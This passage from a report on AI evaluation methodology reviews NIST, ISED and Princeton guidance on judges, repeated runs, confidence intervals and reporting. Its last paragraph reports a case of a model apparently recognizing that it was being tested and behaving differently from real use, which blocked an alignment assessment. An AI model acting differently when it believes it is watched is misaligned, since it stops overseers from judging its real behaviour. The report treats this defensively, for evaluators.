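Official international guidance already supports much of this procedure. It recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model compared, checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and choosing the number of items by power analysis. It also recommends keeping logs from both the judge and the tested model, reading transcripts, and starting with small runs. It describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their methods before collecting data, as best practice.

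The guidance suggests that evaluators consider several judges or rubrics, but it doesn't recommend a second response format. An evaluator could follow all of it and still report a gain that appears only in comparisons. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for what to do when two measurements disagree.

NIST opened a broader draft on the same subject, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft acknowledges that changes in prompt format can alter results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs and systematic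 rewording of prompts standard practice. They ran each task five times in their own study of AI agents. The reasoning for rewording prompts would also apply to the judge's instructions.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the most specific guidance on reporting. It recommends reporting the judge's prompt and model version, the extent of human auditing, confidence intervals, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. An evaluator should add all of these to the tables in the worked example. The post also recommends holding back part of a test set so that developers can't train on it.

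In one of its examples, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, and it concludes from their overlapping confidence intervals that there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This comparison can mislead when both models answer the same prompts, because the separate intervals ignore the pairing and can overlap even when the difference is real. The evaluation should report a confidence interval for the difference between the scores.

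*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, describes how organizations can build their own tests of a system's real-world impact. The method is general, so the evaluator still has to choose between ratings and comparisons.

Published reports often don't follow even the basic guidance. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Laboratories' model cards and blog posts also use incompatible layouts and leave out details readers need. To check a reported gain across formats, a reader needs the starting model's score, tie rates and results for each prompt in both formats.

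If a policy behaves differently in tests than in real use, neither ratings nor comparisons of its test answers will show how it behaves in real use, and no reporting table can fix this. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested. Evaluators can reduce this risk by drawing prompts from real use, and should report any answers or reasoning in which the policy mentions a test.
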